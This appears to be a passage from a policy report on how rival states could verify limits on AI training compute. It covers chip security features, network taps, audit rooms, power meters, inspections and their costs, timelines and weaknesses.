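Some of the features these mechanisms need already exist in commercial chips. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, checks its firmware when it starts, and can attest to its software. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated that the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in CNAS (2024). The demonstration tested control over a model on only one kind of processor, and no rival government was trying to break it.

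The published work on flexHEGs from 2025 and 2026 is mostly designs and research plans, including the ARIA-funded study. In April 2026 Ansari rated flexHEG verification as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that seem technically possible but have no working prototype. Ansari gave the next rating down, "speculative", to systems in which several parties must approve a training run. These ratings rely on published literature and take the more cautious view where sources disagree, so a company or government may have made more progress in private. But a private prototype would do little to build trust between rivals until both could examine it.

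Several engineering problems remain open:

- *Speed.* All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari found no published answer on how much this would slow the chip.
- *Scale.* In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. A proof about a large training run has to cover thousands.
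- *Physical security.* O’Gara and colleagues treat resistance to state attackers as a question for further research. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs, even though Intel is an experienced company with a strong commercial reason to protect it.

An enclosure that reliably shows signs of tampering might be enough, since the parties could combine it with inspections. Ansari recommends this standard and compares it with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Such an enclosure would be easier to make than one nobody could open, but China and the US would have to let inspectors into data centres regularly.

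Even this would take years. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites an estimate of four more years before enough chips had it. On these estimates, if the work began in January 2027, the system would be in enough chips between mid-2032 and early 2035. AI could speed up the programming, as Petrie and colleagues hope, but manufacturers would still have to make the devices and data-centre owners would have to replace their chips.

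Petrie and colleagues suggest a cruder version that could be ready sooner. It would use a server's network card as the guarantee processor for the whole machine, and protect the machine with locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. Inspectors would have to compensate for its weaker security and its reliance on commercial components made by one side. Millions of chips already in use would still have no flexHEG. Some could be retrofitted, and the rest would need verification equipment outside the chip.

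## Verification equipment built outside the chip

Engineers could put verification equipment around AI chips that lack a flexHEG, in the network cables, the power supply and the building. Neither side would then have to redesign a processor or trust what its rival had put inside one. Researchers have designed several such systems specifically for agreements between hostile states, and these systems are the main alternative to adapting export-control tools.

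### What states could verify now and in five years

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assessed which AI agreements states could check in unfavourable conditions. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread a large training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to cover small sites too.
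- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to apply detailed rules even to that secret work.

Their verdicts vary widely with the type of agreement:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
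| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A compute limit would regulate computing in data centres, so the verdict on verifying it changes from "no" to "yes". The new verdict is the researchers' judgement of designs that nobody had yet tested at scale, and it depends on governments paying for the work.

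Harack and colleagues doubt that rivals could soon agree on new security features inside AI chips. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A device outside the chip can be much simpler. If it only has to record network traffic, for example, an older factory with fewer secrets to protect could make it while both sides watched. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

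The devices would record what the Prover's computers did, and a separate facility would test the records against the rules. Harack and colleagues call this facility a neutral mutually verified data centre. The Prover and the Verifier would both inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. It would preferably be in a neutral country. Each government might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers there if someone attacked the building. Using several centres in different countries would stop any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to close its own.

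### One check, step by step

The most detailed account of a single check comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes building very powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone. Suppose China is the Prover, the US is the Verifier, and a chatbot in a Chinese data centre answers a customer's question:

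1. A network tap, a device on the data centre's cables, computes hashes of all the traffic passing through. The hashes commit China to that data without revealing it.
2. The tap sends the hashes to both governments. China computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending the US nothing else.
3. China keeps the full data, with a list saying which job each part belongs to.
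4. Later, the US picks some of the hashes at random. China could not have known which ones it would pick.
5. China feeds the matching data into a sealed audit room. Computers built by each side check the data against the hashes, then rerun the job to see whether it produces the same answer.
6. The computers check whether the job was allowed. If the two sides' computers agree, the result leaves the room. Normally it says only that the chosen records passed. If they failed, it identifies the hashes of the suspicious data.

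China fails outright if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If a rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, so the parties would investigate. They would also investigate if the American and Chinese computers produced different results, and in that case no result would leave the room.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which copies a signal without processing it. Cankaya chose this approach because researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

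The US would not need to check many records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records makes no difference. A forbidden training run would be much easier to find. Suppose China used 29,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for the run and recorded the work as answers to customers. About 29% of the records would be false, and ten checks would probably be enough:

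1 − (1 − 0.29)^10 ≈ 0.97

This assumes that the records represent every chip's work equally and that a rerun exposes every false one.

The MIRI draft puts the audit room inside the Prover's data centre, so confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues prefer neutral territory because a host can interfere with equipment on its own soil. They worry most about cases where the Verifier brings secret tests, for example to find out whether a model can help design weapons. Checking the size of a training run requires no secret tests, so the US would risk less by checking a compute limit in China.

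### Training that the records leave out

A government that wanted to cheat might leave a training run out of the records. The equipment that Cankaya and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. It could catch a secretly trained model leaving the data centre, but it would not directly detect the training. To detect the training, the Verifier has to account for how every chip in the building is used over time.

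Power meters would help the US detect chips falsely reported as idle. Suppose China's records explain the work of 71,000 chips and describe the other 29,000 as idle. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those 29,000 would draw about 41 megawatts if they were training a model, far more than if they were idle. But China could instead say that all 100,000 chips had worked on the declared jobs and that its software was inefficient. The meters could not disprove this. The US would need to know how quickly the jobs should have run on that hardware, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem.

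More detailed power readings might reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody could do this reliably in 2025, even when the owner was not trying to hide anything. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea on an Nvidia H200. Its recordings cover training, answering users and unrelated computing, and some include periods of training that the researchers hid inside work declared as answering users.

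Reruns also have a weakness, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the answer slightly. The audit computers therefore have to accept small differences, and a Prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a large model this way in under three days. Software that always adds in the same order would largely solve the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such software in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

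### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, interviewed 18 experts and reviewed earlier proposals. They grouped the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that keep reliable logs of their own work | The Verifier may distrust the chipmaker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
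| Network taps | Devices that copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings that show whether the declared work adds up, together with reruns | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees willing to report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
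| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Third countries cannot easily check the evidence |

If one layer fails, a cheater still has to defeat the others. A government that found a way to send false data past the network taps would also have to make the power readings match and keep its engineers quiet. If two independent layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, their combined chance would be 91%:

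1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

The real figure would probably be lower because the layers are only partly independent. Taps and power meters in the same building depend on the same guards, for example, and a corrupt inspection team could tamper with both.

Adding layers also helps only if they cover every way to cheat. According to Baker and colleagues, a Verifier has to confirm that the declared work is described accurately and obeys the rules, that known chips did no other work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A sensible cheater will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If the Verifier had a 95% chance of finding a false record but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system would be about 40% effective, and more taps in declared buildings would not raise that figure.

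Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They might not work well between rival states, because an engineer in either country who told a foreign inspector about a secret military training run could be prosecuted for espionage. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheaters could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so every layer would have serious gaps in the near term.

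### Inspectors, chip counts and cameras

A much simpler system could start almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by two of its researchers, Scher and Thiergart. International inspectors would visit data centres, perhaps under terms like those of the START nuclear treaties, to count the chips and look for tampering. Cameras would watch the site between visits, mainly to check that no declared chips left. Ansari rates inspection as "currently deployable", a much better rating than flexHEG's, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

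This would be nearly enough to verify a limit on chip holdings at declared sites, but a camera cannot show what a chip is computing. Inspectors could reduce that problem by checking the cables. Chips in a large training run must exchange data very quickly, so an agreement could allow fast connections only within small groups of chips. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate from MIRI's work that this could make a forbidden run about a hundred times as expensive. The effect would resemble that of the "fixed set" restriction once proposed for exported chips, but without adding anything to the chip that an outsider could use to restrict it. The cable rules would be much less useful if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

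A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off their chips, as a fallback, if the treaty's technical body could not be sure that the chips complied with the rules. Inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that the chips stayed off. This is easy to verify and reveals no secrets, because a chip that is off processes no data. It would also be very expensive for the owner, and Harack and colleagues set such measures aside because they would badly damage a country's AI industry.

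### How the new equipment compares with reuse

The greatest advantage of outside equipment is that it works with chips from any maker. Cankaya writes in *Research Note* that engineers could add network taps to any AI data centre. An agreement could therefore cover Huawei's chips in China and Google's in the United States, including chips already in use. Export-control tools, by contrast, mainly cover American products sold abroad.

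Equipment outside the chip is also easier to trust, because neither side has to rely on firmware that only Nvidia can read. But while a simple splitter only copies a signal, the gateway in the 2026 paper receives and forwards all the traffic, so a hidden fault could cut a data centre off from its customers. That is still much less dangerous than a kill switch inside the chips, because the chips would keep working and the owner could bypass the gateway if it was willing to break the agreement.

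Reusing export-control tools is far cheaper than building new verification equipment. Cankaya's MIRI draft sets a target of keeping verification below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. At $25,000 a chip, 29,000 chips cost about $725 million, so verification equipment for that one site could cost $7 million to $73 million. IAPS estimated that a worldwide network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, but the servers would show only roughly where the chips were.

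Reuse is also further ahead. Nvidia's location software already covers more than 100,000 chips, while network taps for verification are at the pilot stage. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests the taps could be ready in one to two years. Plan A is a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US-China agreement to slow AI development. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment. But Amodo, an engineering firm working on the hardware, judged most of the necessary work to be behind schedule or not yet started, according to *Fides*, an anonymous software project that simulates a network tap.

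### What the new schemes still borrow from export control

Taps and meters cannot monitor a building that the Verifier does not know about. In a comment on the online version of the MIRI draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader pointed out that the scheme would at least need a chip-tracking system that both sides trusted. One reply was that this is true but outside the draft's scope, because the solutions are mostly political.

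Plan A would use commercial records to find existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help investigators find the rest. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. Plan A estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of all chips. If Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is right and the untraced chips are of average speed, the other 1.5% would amount to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million chips to remain untraced, so 98.5% may be optimistic.

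Baker and colleagues say a chip registry is not strictly necessary but would make verification easier. Like Scher and Thiergart, they see export controls as a way to keep AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, in this case those willing to cooperate. A country such as Malaysia might object to being left out as strongly as China objects to the present controls.

### Leaks, targets and trust

A government may refuse to allow foreign devices near its most secret computing. Harack and colleagues warn that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip, even when its security features are on. The H200 recordings appear to contain ten million measurements a second. Readings that detailed would have to stay inside the audit room, and only totals for a large group of chips could safely leave.

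The designers considered the risk that a tap could secretly do more than its stated job, as UNSCOM's camera equipment reportedly did. The Prover receives a copy of everything a tap sends out by cable, so a secret message sent that way would be hard to hide from it. The tap might still contain a radio transmitter, so the parties would need sensors to detect unexplained signals and would occasionally have to take devices apart.

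Human inspectors are harder to control because nobody can erase what they remember. Harack and colleagues leave open how large a part people should play. Human assessors could fill in while automated tests are being developed, give a final overall judgement, or step in when the tests suggest a problem. In one arrangement, an assessor would examine the evidence in the neutral data centre and report only "yes" or "no" on each question. Afterwards the assessor might be banned for several years from working for any government or leading AI company. Harack and colleagues also consider having assessors live in isolation for years, but admit that this would be unworkable in most cases.

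The locations of data centres are also sensitive, since an enemy could bomb them. Baker and colleagues argue that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the danger, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But missile silos are built to survive an attack, whereas data centres depend on exposed transformers and cooling equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest that armies could keep some chips in containers and move them between undisclosed places. That would protect the chips but make them harder to inspect and easier to use for a secret training run.

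In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A's supporters are wrong to call its verification "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the starting count, the inspectors, the people who settle disputes, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. This is right, and every arms control treaty requires most of the same trust. The new equipment mainly removes the need to trust a rival's chips. Friedman adds that monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in an agreement, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal showed.

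### Pilots and research in 2026

In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that AI computing would remain largely unverifiable unless governments decided to build the necessary systems, and Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. No state has deployed such a system at scale, but engineers have begun to build small ones. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. A rack is tiny compared with 29,000 chips, but Cankaya and colleagues argue that even one server could be a representative test, because a larger system would mostly use more of the same equipment. A test that small would not cover guards, inspectors or a government's determined attempts to cheat.

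The field is small. A workshop on treaty verification, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, drew about 40 people, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Many of the same researchers also write the main reports. Miles Brundage is an author of both the Oxford report and the six-layer study, and Scher contributed to both the Oxford report and MIRI's. Their broad agreement that outside equipment could work is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate teams, especially since the group includes no Chinese government engineers.

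The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It also wants BIS to track where American chips are sold. Bessent did not mention verification when he set out the American agenda for the dialogue in November.
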